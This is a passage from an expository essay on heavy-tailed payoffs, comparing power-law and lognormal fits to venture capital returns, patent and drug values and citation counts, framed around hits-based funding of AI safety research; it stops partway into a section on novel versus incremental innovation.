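# Power-law returns in venture capital and hits-based funding of AI safety research

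## Heavy-tailed payoffs and why a funder should care

Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in return for part ownership. Most of these investments disappoint, and a few companies that grow enormously produce most of the profit. Payoffs from research and invention are similarly uneven. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, argued that charitable funders should expect the same pattern and accept many failed grants for the sake of a few very large successes, an approach known as hits-based giving. Much AI safety funding follows this reasoning, which depends on the statistical claim that project payoffs have a heavy tail.

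Human height does not have a heavy tail. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (Newman) gives the tallest and shortest men on record as 272 and 57 centimetres, a ratio of 4.8. In a group with 399 men of about 180 centimetres, the tallest man on record would contribute less than 0.4% of the combined height. Wealth is far more concentrated. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) analysed the fortunes of the 400 richest Americans in 2003. The average was about $2.4 billion, but Bill Gates had $46 billion, close to 5% of the list's total wealth, even though everyone else on the list was also extremely rich. Knowing the average lets you guess another man's height fairly well, but not another person's fortune.

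A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme outcomes are common enough to make up a large share of the total. The stricter textbook definition requires the chance of exceeding a given size to fall more slowly than any exponential decay. Two heavy-tailed distributions, the lognormal and the power law, often come up in arguments about funding.

### Lognormals and power laws

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. Values far above the middle are then much more common than they would be if the quantity itself followed a bell curve.

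A quantity follows a power law if, above some minimum x_min, the density of outcomes of size x is

f(x) = C · x^(−α)

where C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one and α is the exponent. Doubling x always divides the density by the same number, 2^α, which is about 4.9 when α is 2.3. That holds between $1 million and $2 million and equally between $1 billion and $2 billion. Newman proves that no other distribution looks the same at every scale in this way. A lower α means a slower decline and more extreme outcomes. Few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, and the claim is usually only about the tail.

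On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power-law density is a straight line with slope −α, because ln f(x) = −α ln x + constant. For a lognormal, the formula has an extra term in (ln x)², so the line bends downward. If the logarithm has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the slope at x is −1 − (ln x − μ)/σ², which gets steeper as x increases. Very large outcomes are therefore rarer under a lognormal than under a power law that matches it at lower values, but the difference may become clear only over a wide range of x. With σ = 2, a thousandfold increase in x steepens the slope by 1.7, and the bend is easy to see. With σ = 10, the same increase steepens it by only 0.07, and the curve looks straight. Newman points out that multiplying a hundred random factors gives σ = 10 if each factor typically moves the result up or down by a factor of about 2.7.

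A plot that looks straight on logarithmic axes is weak evidence of a power law. Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 100 from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three looked roughly straight. At that sample size, their formal test could not reject the power law for any of them. They also tested 24 real data sets that people had thought followed power laws. Seventeen were consistent with one, but they could rule out the lognormal for only one data set, the sizes of web downloads. The 400 fortunes failed the test, because even the best-fitting α, about 2.3, fits them poorly.

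A funder who only cares that a few projects will dominate doesn't need to know which heavy-tailed distribution payoffs follow. The choice of distribution matters when the funder extrapolates beyond the data. Clauset and colleagues warn that two curves that coincide over the range of the data can imply enormously different odds for events much larger than any in the sample, and a funder looking for hits is hoping for such an event.

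Here α always means the exponent of the density. Many authors instead quote the exponent for the chance of exceeding x, which is α − 1 because that chance equals (x/x_min)^(−(α−1)). *Power Laws in Economics* (Gabaix, 2016) puts the exponent for wealth at around 1.5, which is 2.5 in the notation used here. *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions* (Mitzenmacher, 2001) uses the same convention as Gabaix. The two exponents are easy to confuse, and reading Gabaix's 1.5 as a density exponent would wrongly imply that average wealth is infinite.

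### How much the top holds

Suppose a power law holds above x_min and α is greater than 2. The fraction of cases larger than x is (x/x_min)^(−(α−1)). The fraction of the total that those cases hold is (x/x_min)^(−(α−2)), which is larger because each case now counts in proportion to its size. Eliminate x between the two and you get the share W that belongs to the top fraction p:

W = p^((α−2)/(α−1))

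At α = 2.3 the exponent is 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. The top 1% then hold 0.01^0.23, or about 35%, of the total, and the top 10% hold about 59%. At α = 3 the exponent is 1/2, so the top 1% hold 10% and the top 10% hold about 32%.

| α | Share of top 1% | Share of top 10% | Share of bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 66% | 81% | 6% |
| 2.3 | 35% | 59% | 15% |
| 2.5 | 22% | 46% | 21% |
| 3 | 10% | 32% | 29% |

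If projects of equal cost had payoffs like the second row, a funder whose selection process turned away the best 1% would lose more than twice as much value as one that turned away the entire worse half. Avoiding failures would be a minor skill for such a funder, and not missing the exceptional project would be the major one. (Nobody knows in advance which projects are in the top 1%, of course, and a selection process can be bad at both.)

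These shares are very sensitive to α. Newman started the tail of the 2003 fortunes at $600 million and got an α of 2.09, while Clauset and colleagues started it at $900 million and got 2.3 from the same list. Under the formula, the top 1% of the tail hold 68% of its wealth if α is 2.09 and 35% if it is 2.3. Anyone who quotes a top share based on a fitted exponent should probably include a wide range.

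### Averages that do not settle down

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For a power law, it equals x_min · (α−1)/(α−2). At α = 2.3, that is 4.3 times the minimum, and about 85% of outcomes fall below it, so a typical result falls well short of the average even when nothing has gone wrong. The average grows without limit as α falls towards 2, and is infinite at 2 or below.

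A power law with an exponent α of 2 or less has an infinite mean, even though any actual list of numbers drawn from it has a finite average. Newman explains that the average of one sample is then no guide to the average of the next, because it is usually modest but occasionally one gigantic value makes it far higher. Collecting more data doesn't solve this problem. The typical largest value among n draws grows like n^(1/(α−1)), so at α = 1.8 a sample ten times the size has a largest value about 18 times as big. The total therefore grows faster than the number of draws, and the average rises by a factor of roughly 1.8 for every tenfold increase in sample size.

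When α is between 2 and 3, the average is finite but the variance (the usual measure of spread) is infinite. Sample averages converge, but very slowly. With finite-variance data, you can halve the error in an average by collecting four times as many observations. At α = 2.3, you need about twenty times as many. The standard margin of error assumes a finite variance, so it will be too small.

Real payoffs have limits, so only the model can have an infinite average. Newman gives the example of forest fires, which cannot be larger than the forest. But a limit far above anything in the data does little to steady the average of a small sample, and funders have small samples. If one grant in a hundred is a hit, a funder has about a 60% chance of making 50 grants without one. The funder would learn little from such a run about whether its grants were good on average.

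### Where the skew comes from

Multiplication is the simplest source of heavy-tailed payoffs. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and sums of many independent random amounts tend towards a bell curve, so the product tends towards a lognormal. *On Power Laws*, an essay about venture funding, illustrates this with a coin game. You start with $1 and flip 100 times, multiplying your money by 1.1 for heads and by 0.9 for tails. The expected value stays at $1, but you end with about 61 cents if you get 50 heads, $4.50 if you get 60, and 8 cents if you get 40. Ten extra heads therefore gain you much more money than ten fewer lose you. Some writers model the output of AI safety researchers multiplicatively too.

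In the essay's next game, which adds elimination, your money doubles every round until you flip tails, and then you stop. Each round halves the number of survivors and doubles what they hold, so the chance of ending with at least x is proportional to 1/x, a power law with α = 2. The essay ties this result to a multiplier that offsets the odds of elimination, but a power law doesn't require that offset. If a fraction q survives each round and the survivors' money grows by a factor m, the outcomes follow a power law with α = 1 + ln(1/q)/ln m, which equals 2 when the multiplier offsets the odds (m = 1/q).

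Proportional growth can produce either a lognormal or a power law. If companies grow and shrink at random, and the spread of growth rates is the same for large and small ones, Gabaix explains that their sizes follow a lognormal that keeps getting wider. If companies cannot shrink below some minimum size, the distribution settles into a power law instead. Mitzenmacher gives an example with incomes that double with probability 1/3 and halve with probability 2/3. With a minimum income, the chance of earning at least x is proportional to 1/x, and without one the distribution drifts towards a lognormal. Small differences in the process therefore decide the shape, which is one reason why the argument over which distribution fits better has gone on since at least the 1950s for incomes and recurs in other fields.

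A random stopping time can produce a power law, as a floor can. Neumann (2015), in *Power Laws in Venture*, imagines startups that all grow in value at the same steady rate g until they exit, meaning that they are sold or list on a stock market. If exits come at random moments, after i years on average, then α = 1 + 1/(g·i). With continuously compounded growth of 26% a year and an average wait of four years, α is 1.96. The model leaves out a great deal, including the companies that fail, but its returns are very unequal even though no company in it is better than any other.

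Popularity can also produce heavy tails. If a paper attracts new citations in proportion to those it already has, the counts develop a power-law tail, and a paper with a thousand citations need not be a hundred times as good as a paper with ten. A funder therefore can't tell from a lopsided record alone whether a few projects were far better from the start, in which case a good judge might have picked them out, or whether they were simply the ones that kept growing.

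### Funds, grants and alignment research

A venture fund collects money from outside investors, buys stakes in startups over the first few years, and usually has about ten years to turn those stakes back into cash. Suppose it pays $1 million for 10% of a company. That price implies a valuation of $10 million for the whole company, though *On Power Laws* cautions that a valuation is only a figure the founders and investors agreed on, and nobody may be willing to buy the company for that amount. The company later raises money twice more by issuing new shares, and each time the fund's stake shrinks by a fifth, leaving it with 6.4%. Then a larger firm buys the company for $500 million. The fund receives $32 million, a return multiple of 32x. If the fund had made fifty such investments, this one sale would bring back nearly two-thirds of all the money invested, even if the other 49 were worth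 nothing. The fund's managers commonly charge around 2% of the fund each year and keep around a fifth of the profit, so the outside investors receive less than the companies return.

A grantmaker gives the $1 million and gets no stake. No sale ever puts a price on the result, and any benefit goes to other people. The grantmaker can see some kinds of success, such as users, citations, revenue, or follow-on funding, which is money that other funders put in later. But it wants counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. A much-cited paper has very little counterfactual impact if someone else would have published it a month later. The venture investor can mostly ignore this distinction, because the fund gets its $32 million whether or not the company would have found another backer.

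Alignment research, the part of AI safety research aimed at making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, widens the gap. It produces things like training methods, experiments and theoretical arguments. Much of their value, if they have any, depends on how later AI systems behave and whether the people who build those systems use the work. A grantmaker may not learn that value for years, if ever. The questions are whether the payoffs are heavy-tailed enough to justify funding such work as a venture investor would, how anyone could tell without exits or market prices, and how many projects a funder should back in the meantime.

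## How concentrated venture capital returns are

Most startups that raise venture capital lose money for the people who fund them. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) used a commercial database to follow American startups that first raised early-stage venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss. The 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all the money returned.

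Part of that total is guesswork, because databases often have no sale price for companies that sold cheaply or stopped raising money. Kerr and colleagues assumed that an acquisition with no reported price returned 1.5 times its cost, and that a company still listed as private after three years without new funding returned a quarter of its cost. They got similar results with a wide range of other assumptions. They also cite Sahlman's figures from eleven early-stage venture firms, in which 8% of investments returned more than 5x and produced about 60% of the proceeds.

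The European Investment Fund, a public-private body that invests in venture funds, has better records of failure. The funds it backs must send it quarterly reports on the companies they hold, so companies that fail without an announcement stay in the data. *The European venture capital landscape* (Prencipe, 2017) uses these reports to study 3,592 investments made in young companies between 1996 and 2015. By the end of that period, 2,065 of the investments had ended in a sale, a stock market listing or a write-off. Of these, 57% returned less than a quarter of the money invested. The 4% that returned more than five times the money invested produced almost half of the proceeds.

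| Sample | Lost money | Returned more than 5x | Share of proceeds from those above 5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| US startups first funded 1985–2009 | 55% | 6% | about 50% |
| Eleven early-stage venture firms | 64% | 8% | about 60% |
| European exits, 1996–2015 | 70% | 4% | almost 50% |

Weighted by the amount invested, European venture investments returned an average of 1.16x and a median of 0.12x before fees. Half of the money therefore went into companies that returned 12 cents or less per euro, but the investments together still made a small profit. An exit above 5x returned, on average, 44% of the size of the fund that made the investment.

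Returns are concentrated at successful firms too. Kerr and colleagues obtained the full record of one highly regarded firm that had invested more than $1 billion over a decade. About 60% of its investments lost money, and 10% returned more than five times the amount invested. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) reports that about 8% of the investments in the same portfolio produced about 55% of gross returns.

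### The shape of the tail

Returns are extremely concentrated in all of these samples. It is harder to establish whether they follow a power law, though many venture investors assume they do.

The best-known evidence for a power law comes from AngelList, an online platform for investing in startups. Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, examined 1,808 early-stage investments, all at least a year old. Among those that had made money, the top 1% had returned at least 22x, and the best-fitting power law had an α of about 2.3. A lognormal distribution fit the data closely up to about 10x but declined too fast beyond that. The best investment had returned more than 100x, which would be virtually impossible under that lognormal, so Othman rejected it in favour of the power law.

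Othman's rejection of the lognormal is weaker than it sounds, because Othman only compared the curves on a graph and gave no test statistic. The lognormal also had to match the overall spread of the returns, including many modest ones. A lognormal fitted only to the large returns might have done much better.

Another problem is that many of the returns existed only on paper. AngelList generally values a company at the price of its latest funding round, and no outside auditor had checked the valuations. Such valuations tend to be too high. Jackson and Strebulaev mark down the latest valuation of every company that is still private by 32%, because earlier work by Gornall and Strebulaev found that private companies valued at $1 billion or more were overvalued by 48% on average. AngelList also had a commercial interest in the result, since Othman used it to argue for investing broadly in startups.

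Prencipe ran a more formal test on realized returns, following the procedure that Clauset and colleagues recommend. After excluding investments that returned nothing, Prencipe found that the best-fitting power law started at 2.35x and had an α of 2.45, with 244 investments in the tail. Prencipe then drew a thousand artificial data sets from that power law. About 92% of them fitted it worse than the real returns did, so the test gave no reason to reject the power law.

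The European data give no reason to prefer a power law to a lognormal distribution. The power law fitted clearly better than an exponential distribution, but the lognormal fitted very slightly better than the power law, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Prencipe cites a rule of thumb that distinguishing a power law from a lognormal takes more than 300 observations in the tail. The European data have fewer than that, even though they cover twenty years of investing through 355 funds.

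*Power Laws in Venture* lists sixteen other estimates of α, which range from 1.68 to 2.27 and mostly fall below 2. Neumann calculated several of them from summary charts, with an error of perhaps 0.1 to 0.2, and the list mixes investment returns with company valuations and revenue growth, so these estimates should probably count for less than the two fits to individual investments. The disagreement still matters when calculating an expected value, because the average return is infinite if α is 1.9 and finite if it is 2.45.

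The choice of distribution also matters for estimating the largest outcomes. The highest multiple in the European sample was 139x, but Kerr and colleagues report that the venture firm Sequoia made 320 times its money on Google, and Othman puts Peter Thiel's return on an early stake in Facebook at about 2,200x. For a power law that starts at 2.35x, as Prencipe's does, lowering α from 2.45 to 2.3 makes a return above 1,000x about two and a half times as likely, and a lognormal would give a different estimate again. The data show fairly well how much of the money comes from exits above 5x, but they are a poor guide to how often returns as large as Sequoia's on Google occur.

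### Companies that never get a price

A stake in a private company gets a market price only when the company goes public, is acquired or raises more money, and all three are more likely if it has done well. Average returns calculated only from companies with prices are therefore too high. Cochrane (2005) developed a way to correct for this in *The risk and return of venture capital*.

Cochrane's data covered more than 16,000 funding rounds in 7,765 companies between 1987 and June 2000. He could calculate a return to the final outcome for only about 22% of the rounds. Almost half were in companies that were still private, 9% were in companies that had gone out of business, and most of the others had ended in a listing or sale whose terms were missing from the data. The average return on the rounds he could measure was 698%.

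Such a figure could be very misleading. If every startup listed as soon as it had grown tenfold, and no others listed, every recorded return would be tenfold even if nearly all startups failed. The recorded returns would depend only on the threshold for listing.

You can still estimate how startups grow from when they list. If 10% of them list within a year, a startup has a 10% chance of growing tenfold in a year. The percentages that list by the second, third and fourth years let you separate average growth from its spread, because average growth (in logarithms) accumulates in proportion to time, while the spread increases only with the square root of time. If average growth is high and the spread is small, nearly all the startups list at about the same age. If growth is slow on average but varies enormously, a few list early and others list gradually over many years.

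Real companies have no sharp threshold, so Cochrane built a model with a gradual one. Each company's value changes every quarter by a random factor drawn from a lognormal distribution. The chance of a listing or sale rises smoothly with the company's value, and the chance of going out of business rises once the value drops below some low level. For any combination of average growth, spread and thresholds, the model gives the probability of every outcome in the data, including staying private. Cochrane then searched for the combination that made the actual data most likely.

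The raw returns show a clear sign of selection. Average log returns normally grow in proportion to the holding period, so the five-year average should be about five times the one-year average. In Cochrane's data, the average rose slightly for investments that took up to two years to exit and then stopped rising. That makes sense if companies exit once they have grown enough.

After the correction, the average return is 59% a year. The raw figure of 698% is a total over the whole life of each investment, so comparing the two, as is often done, overstates the size of the correction. The average log return, which describes how a typical investment grows, is 15% a year, compared with 15.9% for the American stock market over the same period.

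The 59% is so much higher than the 15% because companies vary so widely. With lognormal growth, this variation raises the average return by half the variance. Cochrane estimated a standard deviation of 89% a year, and half of 0.89 squared is about 0.40, so roughly 40 of the 59 percentage points come from the variation. The typical company did no better than the stock market, and most of the average came from a small chance of a huge payoff.

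Cochrane got similar results when he excluded data after 1997, and again when he treated every company still private in June 2000 as worthless. He also found that the smallest companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange had comparably large average returns and volatility over the same years, so the pattern may have more to do with small, risky companies than with venture capital itself.

Data that leave out failed companies make venture investing look more profitable and less concentrated than it is. If a hundred worthless companies were added to a list of exits, the average return would fall, and the winners would have the same share of the proceeds but make up a smaller fraction of the list. The AngelList sample has this problem too, because it includes only investments that had already exited or whose valuation had changed.

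Cochrane reports that a lognormal distribution fits the returns he observed well, which is hard to reconcile with Othman's conclusion. Cochrane's corrected estimates can't settle whether returns are lognormal, because his model assumes lognormal growth.

### A few hundred investors

Spreading money over many companies evens out returns to some extent. In Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance*, funds that started in 2017 had a median multiple of 1.89x, and a fund needed 4.08x to reach the top tenth. That is a wide gap for people choosing between funds, but nothing like the gap between a write-off and a 100x exit. (These multiples count companies that the funds have not yet sold.)

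The profits of individual investors are far more uneven. Jackson and Strebulaev collected the names and career histories of about 103,000 people who had worked at American venture firms between 1996 and 2025, mostly from archived copies of the firms' websites. They could link 16,425 of them to at least one investment. They counted an investment as successful if the company went public, sold for at least five times the capital it had raised, or reached a valuation of $1 billion. Of these investors, 38% had at least one success, and 6% had six or more.

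They could also estimate dollar profits for 12,151 of the investors by subtracting the cost of each stake from its value at exit, after allowing for later share issues. For companies that had not exited, they used the latest valuation, less the 32% discount. These profits totaled about $1.2 trillion in 2024 dollars. The top 1% of investors, about 120 people, accounted for 57% of the total, and the top 5% for 90%.

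These shares are not directly comparable with the earlier ones for investments, because they are shares of net profit. Many investors lost money over their careers, which shrinks the total and raises the leaders' share. An investor can also rank higher by making larger investments or staying in the business longer. Even so, between 60% and 80% of the investors had no cumulative profit, depending on how much Jackson and Strebulaev deducted for what the same money would have earned in the stock market.

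### Skill, luck and access

Luck alone could produce much of this concentration. The profit data contain about 98,000 investor-company pairs, or roughly eight per investor. Suppose that one pair in a thousand is a gigantic hit and that nobody has any ability to pick them. There would then be about 98 hits, held by at most 0.8% of investors. Finding evidence of anything beyond luck requires testing whether investors who have succeeded once are more likely to succeed again.

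An investor's past success moderately predicts later success. Jackson and Strebulaev compared investments made in the same year, adjusting for industry, location, company age and funding stage. An investment was 1.8 percentage points more likely to succeed if the investor already had one success through a different fund, and 6.7 points more likely if the investor had at least five. Only about 14% of investments succeeded overall, so 6.7 points is a large advantage. They also cite a study by Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf, which found that the identity of the investor on a startup's board predicted success far better than the identity of the investor's firm, but still explained only 12% of the variation in whether companies went public.

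A good record is therefore informative, but individual winners are still hard to spot. At the large firm that Kerr and colleagues studied, partners scored each startup when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and eventual returns was 0.1. Startups that did extremely well had received much the same range of scores as startups that failed. A sample of angel investors, who put their own money into very young companies, did no better.

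This evidence covers only startups that the investors had chosen to fund, so it cannot show how well they recognised hopeless applicants. They may have been much better at that, but their ranking of the companies they funded was nearly useless.

Kerr and colleagues argue that venture firms cope with this by paying for information in stages. They imagine a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected value is $100, so it isn't worth funding outright. Suppose a cheap trial has a 10% chance of going well, and the project then has a 10% chance of succeeding. The overall chance of success is still 1%, but the investor pays the $110 only after a good trial, when the project's expected value is $1,000, or $890 more than it costs. Since only one trial in ten goes well, the trial is worth running if it costs less than $89. An investor with no special skill at prediction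 can therefore make money by stopping early when trials go badly and putting much more into the companies that pass.

Repeated success could also come from access to better deals. The founders of a promising startup can often choose their investors, and they may prefer famous ones. One lucky hit would then bring an investor better opportunities, and the resulting record would look like skill.

Jackson and Strebulaev tested this idea with the Midas List, a ranking of 100 leading venture investors that *Forbes* has published almost every year since 2001. *Forbes* does not disclose its exact formula, so they built their own version, which gave investors points for the value of the companies they had backed. Their top 100 included about 60% of the American venture investors who made the real list. They then compared investors whom *Forbes* had unexpectedly included with those it had unexpectedly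 left out, over the three years before and after each list.

After the list came out, the unexpected inclusions became 5.5 percentage points more likely in a given year to make an investment that later succeeded, a relative increase of about 10%. Most of the gain came from companies that later reached valuations of $5 billion or more.

A magazine ranking is unlikely to make anyone a better judge of startups. Jackson and Strebulaev found that the companies investors already held did not improve after the ranking, so the publicity probably didn't help companies directly, for instance by attracting customers or staff. They conclude that it mainly got investors into better deals.

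A second comparison, of people close to the cutoff, gave less consistent results. Jackson and Strebulaev compared the last five people on each list with the five they estimated had just missed it. Being on the list made almost no difference to the overall chance of making a successful investment. When they compared ten people on each side, the difference was larger but not statistically significant. People on the list were more likely to invest in a company that later reached $5 billion, by 14 percentage points in the narrower comparison and 9 in the wider one. Some positive results are to be expected when testing so many outcomes, but it is encouraging that this one appeared in each comparison.

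The study also may not correctly identify who just missed the list. *Forbes* asks firms directly which partner deserves credit for each deal, so a surprising inclusion may reflect achievements missing from the researchers' data. The two groups had been following similar paths before the list appeared, which makes this less of a concern but does not rule it out. Access probably explains part of investors' repeated success, but the study cannot show how much. It also cannot separate skill at choosing companies from skill at helping them afterwards.

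The advantage, whatever its source, may not reach the funds' own investors. Jackson and Strebulaev studied 3,256 funds and found that teams with certain backgrounds, such as a successful startup career, backed more successful companies, but those backgrounds did not predict the fund's return after fees. The best venture capitalists may charge enough to keep the gains, or the available data on fund returns may be too poor to show the connection.

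## How concentrated the payoffs from research and invention are

Venture investors look for companies that could grow enormously, so the skew in their returns might come from the companies they choose and reveal little about research in general. Data on patents, university licences and new drugs help test whether the skew is more general. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, compared eight sets of data on inventions and innovations. The most valuable 10% of cases accounted for between 48% and 93% of the total value, depending on the data set. They concluded that many failures are not a reason to judge a public technology programme harshly, because the few big successes matter more, but warned that even a large portfolio remains risky.

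The companion paper *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000) gives the details of each data set. The exponents in the last column describe roughly the most valuable quarter of cases.

| Data set | Measure of value | Cases | Share of top 10% | Tail exponent α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents on German inventions | Owners' estimates | 772 | 84–88% | 1.87 |
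| Patents on American inventions | Owners' estimates | 222 | 81–85% | 1.43 |
| Harvard patents | Royalties, 1977–95 | 118 | 84% | 1.71 |
| Patents of six universities | Royalties in a single year | 350–466 | 91.5–93% | 1.61–1.65 |
| Startups, first sample | Investors' gain or loss | 383 | 62% | 1.97 |
| Startups, second sample | Investors' gain or loss | 670 | 59% | 1.90 |
| Venture-backed companies after listing | Share value in 1995 | 110 | 62% | 1.82 |
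| New drugs, 1970s | Profits before research costs | 98 | 55% | 2.22 |
| New drugs, 1980–84 | Profits before research costs | 66 | 48% | 2.36 |

Three of the eight data sets come from venture capital, counting the two groups of drugs as one data set. Removing those three doesn't change the range, because drugs have the lowest share and university royalties the highest, with the venture samples in between at about 60%.

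The owners of the patents in the first two rows had applied for them in Germany in 1977 and had paid DM 16,075 in fees to keep each one until it expired in 1995. *Apportioning Value In Patent Portfolio License And Sale Agreements* (Vigil and Zhang, 2022) reports that owners were asked for the smallest sum they would have accepted for the patent, had they known how profitable it would be. They chose among five bands, the highest of which had no upper limit, so the estimates are least certain for the most valuable patents, which account for most of the total value. For the American inventions, Scherer and colleagues had to assume that the most valuable patents were worth $200 million or $250 million on average, so the table gives a range.

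The figures for the six universities cover royalties from a single year, so they miss patents that have stopped earning or haven't yet started. This may be why royalties look more concentrated there than at Harvard, whose figures cover 18 years.

Several of the samples also leave out failures. The survey covered only patents kept in force for their full term, and the drug samples include only drugs that reached the market. Grabowski and Vernon report in *The Distribution of Sales Revenues from Pharmaceutical Innovation* that the less profitable half of the 1980–84 drugs produced 8% of the profits, which leaves 92% for the more profitable half. If four other projects had failed for every drug that reached the market, the more profitable half would be the top tenth of all projects, and the top tenth's share would be 92% instead of 48%. A research funder's own record includes failures, so the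 funder should expect its top tenth to have a share closer to the higher figure.

Grabowski and Vernon also studied 110 drugs introduced between 1988 and 1992, and the top tenth accounted for 56% of sales. They had to forecast sales for roughly the second half of each drug's 20-year life. The concentration was higher partly because a 1983 law encouraged companies to develop drugs for rare diseases, and most of those drugs sold very little.

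### What renewal fees reveal

Most patents never come up for sale, but in many countries their owners must pay a yearly fee to keep them. An owner who stops paying probably thinks the patent is worth less than the fee. Suppose 30% of owners decline to pay a $100 fee one year, and another 20% decline to pay a $200 fee the next. If each patent's yearly value is constant, 30% are worth less than $100 a year and half are worth less than $200.

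Pakes (1986), in *Patents as Options*, had to deal with a complication. People often apply for a patent before they know what the invention is good for, and may pay a small fee simply to keep the option open. In his model, the value of a patent at age a, just before the fee is due, is

V(a) = max{0, r(a) + β · E[V(a+1)] − c(a)}

where r(a) is the coming year's return, c(a) is the fee, and E[V(a+1)] is the expected value of being able to decide again next year. The factor β, which Pakes set at 0.9, discounts that future value. The owner pays if the second expression in the braces is positive, which can happen even when the fee exceeds this year's return.

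Each year in the model, a patent's owner learns nothing new, finds that the invention will never be profitable, or finds a more profitable use for it. Pakes simulated 20,000 patents at a time and adjusted the model until the simulated patents lapsed at about the same ages as real ones. The real data covered about a million patents each in France and the United Kingdom and 450,000 in Germany. In the fitted model, owners did almost all their learning in the first few years.

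The top 10% of patents accounted for about 69% of the total value in France, 56% in the UK and 47% in Germany. In France, the median patent was worth $534 to its owner and the average was $5,631. Pakes put little weight on the British results because he had no records of the patents that lapsed earliest there.

Germany's figure is lower, but patent value would be more concentrated there than in France if both countries were counted in the same way. The French data covered every application, while the German data covered only granted patents, and the German office granted about 35% of applications. If refused applications, which protect nothing, are counted as zeros, the top tenth of German applications corresponds to the top 29% of granted patents. In Pakes's estimates, the top quarter of granted patents held 75% of the value, so the top tenth of applications held at least that much.

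Renewals are much less informative about the very best patents, because an owner pays the fee whether the patent is worth $50,000 or $50 million. Estimates of the top patents' share of total value therefore depend on the distributions Pakes assumed, a lognormal for initial returns and a thinner-tailed exponential for later improvements. The most valuable French patent in his simulation was worth about $260,000, but the later German survey included one valued at around a billion marks. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the survey measured a sale price and Pakes measured the value of continued protection, but the renewal method probably still understates the extremes. Pakes warned that quite different models might fit the renewal data equally well.

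Later work on renewals also found a strong skew. Deng (2005), in *Renewal Study of European Patents*, re-estimated the same three countries with records from the European Patent Office and again found highly skewed values. Vigil and Zhang compared estimates by industry from three kinds of evidence: French renewals, movements in the owner's share price in the days after an American patent was granted, and citations from later American patents. They report these shares for the top 10%:

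| Field | Renewals | Share prices | Patent citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 55% | 57% | 45% |
| Chemicals | 61% | 60% | 45% |
| Mechanical | 76% | 52% | 35% |
| Electronics | 80–86% | 60% | 42% |

Some of the gap arises because a share price reflects what investors expect when the office grants the patent, and expectations vary less than eventual results. But the measures also rank the fields differently by skewness. Mechanical patents rank second by renewals and last by the other two measures, so any of these columns could be off by more than ten percentage points.

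### Lognormal or power law

*Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions* (Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer, 1997) found that a lognormal distribution fitted the values of the German patents better than a power law or a third, more flexible distribution. *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation* (Scherer, 1998) examined several kinds of data and found that some were close to lognormal and others closer to a power law. Scherer and colleagues later judged the lognormal the best fit in most of the eight data sets.

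All the exponents in the first table except those for drugs are below 2, and a power law with such an exponent has an infinite mean. But a simulation by Scherer and colleagues shows that a lognormal process, whose mean is always finite, can also produce an exponent close to 2. They started 100 imaginary companies at $1,000 each and changed their values every month by a random percentage, with an average of 1.03% and a standard deviation of 18.6%, roughly as for real technology shares. After ten years, the top ten companies held 67% of the value, and the fitted exponent for the top quarter was 2.00. An exponent of about 2 from a sample of that size is therefore no evidence of an infinite mean. The lowest exponent in the table, 1.43, comes from the American patents, whose highest values were partly assumed.

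Scherer and colleagues also asked whether ordinary failure rates could explain the skew. In older data on research projects at 16 large companies, 57% of projects met their technical goals, 65% of those reached the market, and 74% of those earned an adequate return, so 27% succeeded overall. If every success had been worth the same, the top tenth of projects would have held 10/27 of the value, or 37%. The top tenth's share was higher in all eight data sets, so successes must differ greatly in size.

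In a more detailed simulation, companies raced to develop an invention, entered the market in random order and eventually lost their profits to better inventions. The results came close to the drug data only when some inventions were worth far more than others from the start. This is only one possible explanation, but it suggests that a funder's choice of problem can matter as much as whether a project succeeds.

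### Papers and the people who write them

Citations to scientific papers are also heavy-tailed, though less so than patent royalties. Clauset and colleagues analyzed citations to about 415,000 papers published in 1981. By 1997, the average paper had about 16 citations and the most cited had 8,904. Above roughly 160 citations, the counts were consistent with a power law with an α of 3.16. Newman got 3.04 from the same kind of data. Fewer than 1% of the papers reached roughly 160 citations, and the fitted curve implies that they received about 15% of all citations.

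The number of papers per scientist has an even thinner tail. Mitzenmacher traces the idea that it follows a power law to Alfred Lotka, who counted chemists' papers in the 1920s. Clauset and colleagues examined about 400,000 mathematicians, who averaged seven papers each. One had written 1,416, but the α for the most prolific mathematicians was 4.3, high enough for a finite variance. Clauset and colleagues could not rule out a lognormal distribution for either papers or citations, as was the case for nearly all their data sets.

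Industrial research shows a similar inequality between people. *Inventors Are Not Alike* (Ernst, Leptien and Vitt, 2000) studied inventors at 43 German companies in the chemical, electrical and mechanical industries, and found that a small group was responsible for most of each company's technological performance. Measures of each inventor's output can't show how much of the difference comes from ability, because a senior inventor may have a larger team or better equipment, or may put their name on all of the team's work.

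Citations carry some information about value. *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Innovation* (Harhoff, Narin and colleagues, 1999) found that patents kept to full term received significantly more citations than patents whose owners let them lapse. *Science quality and the value of inventions* (Poege et al., 2019) ranked patents by the quality of the scientific work they referred to. Patents linked to the best science were twice as valuable as those linked to the worst, which were worth about the same as patents with no direct link to science. A twofold difference helps predict average value, but it is far smaller than the differences in value between individual patents.

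### Novel and incremental work

A single figure for how skewed the payoffs from research are may combine very different activities. In *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation*, Bresnahan, Greenstein and Yin (2025) studied how companies used the web and smartphones. They separated incremental work, such as a radio station putting its programmes online, from novel work that created a new kind of service.

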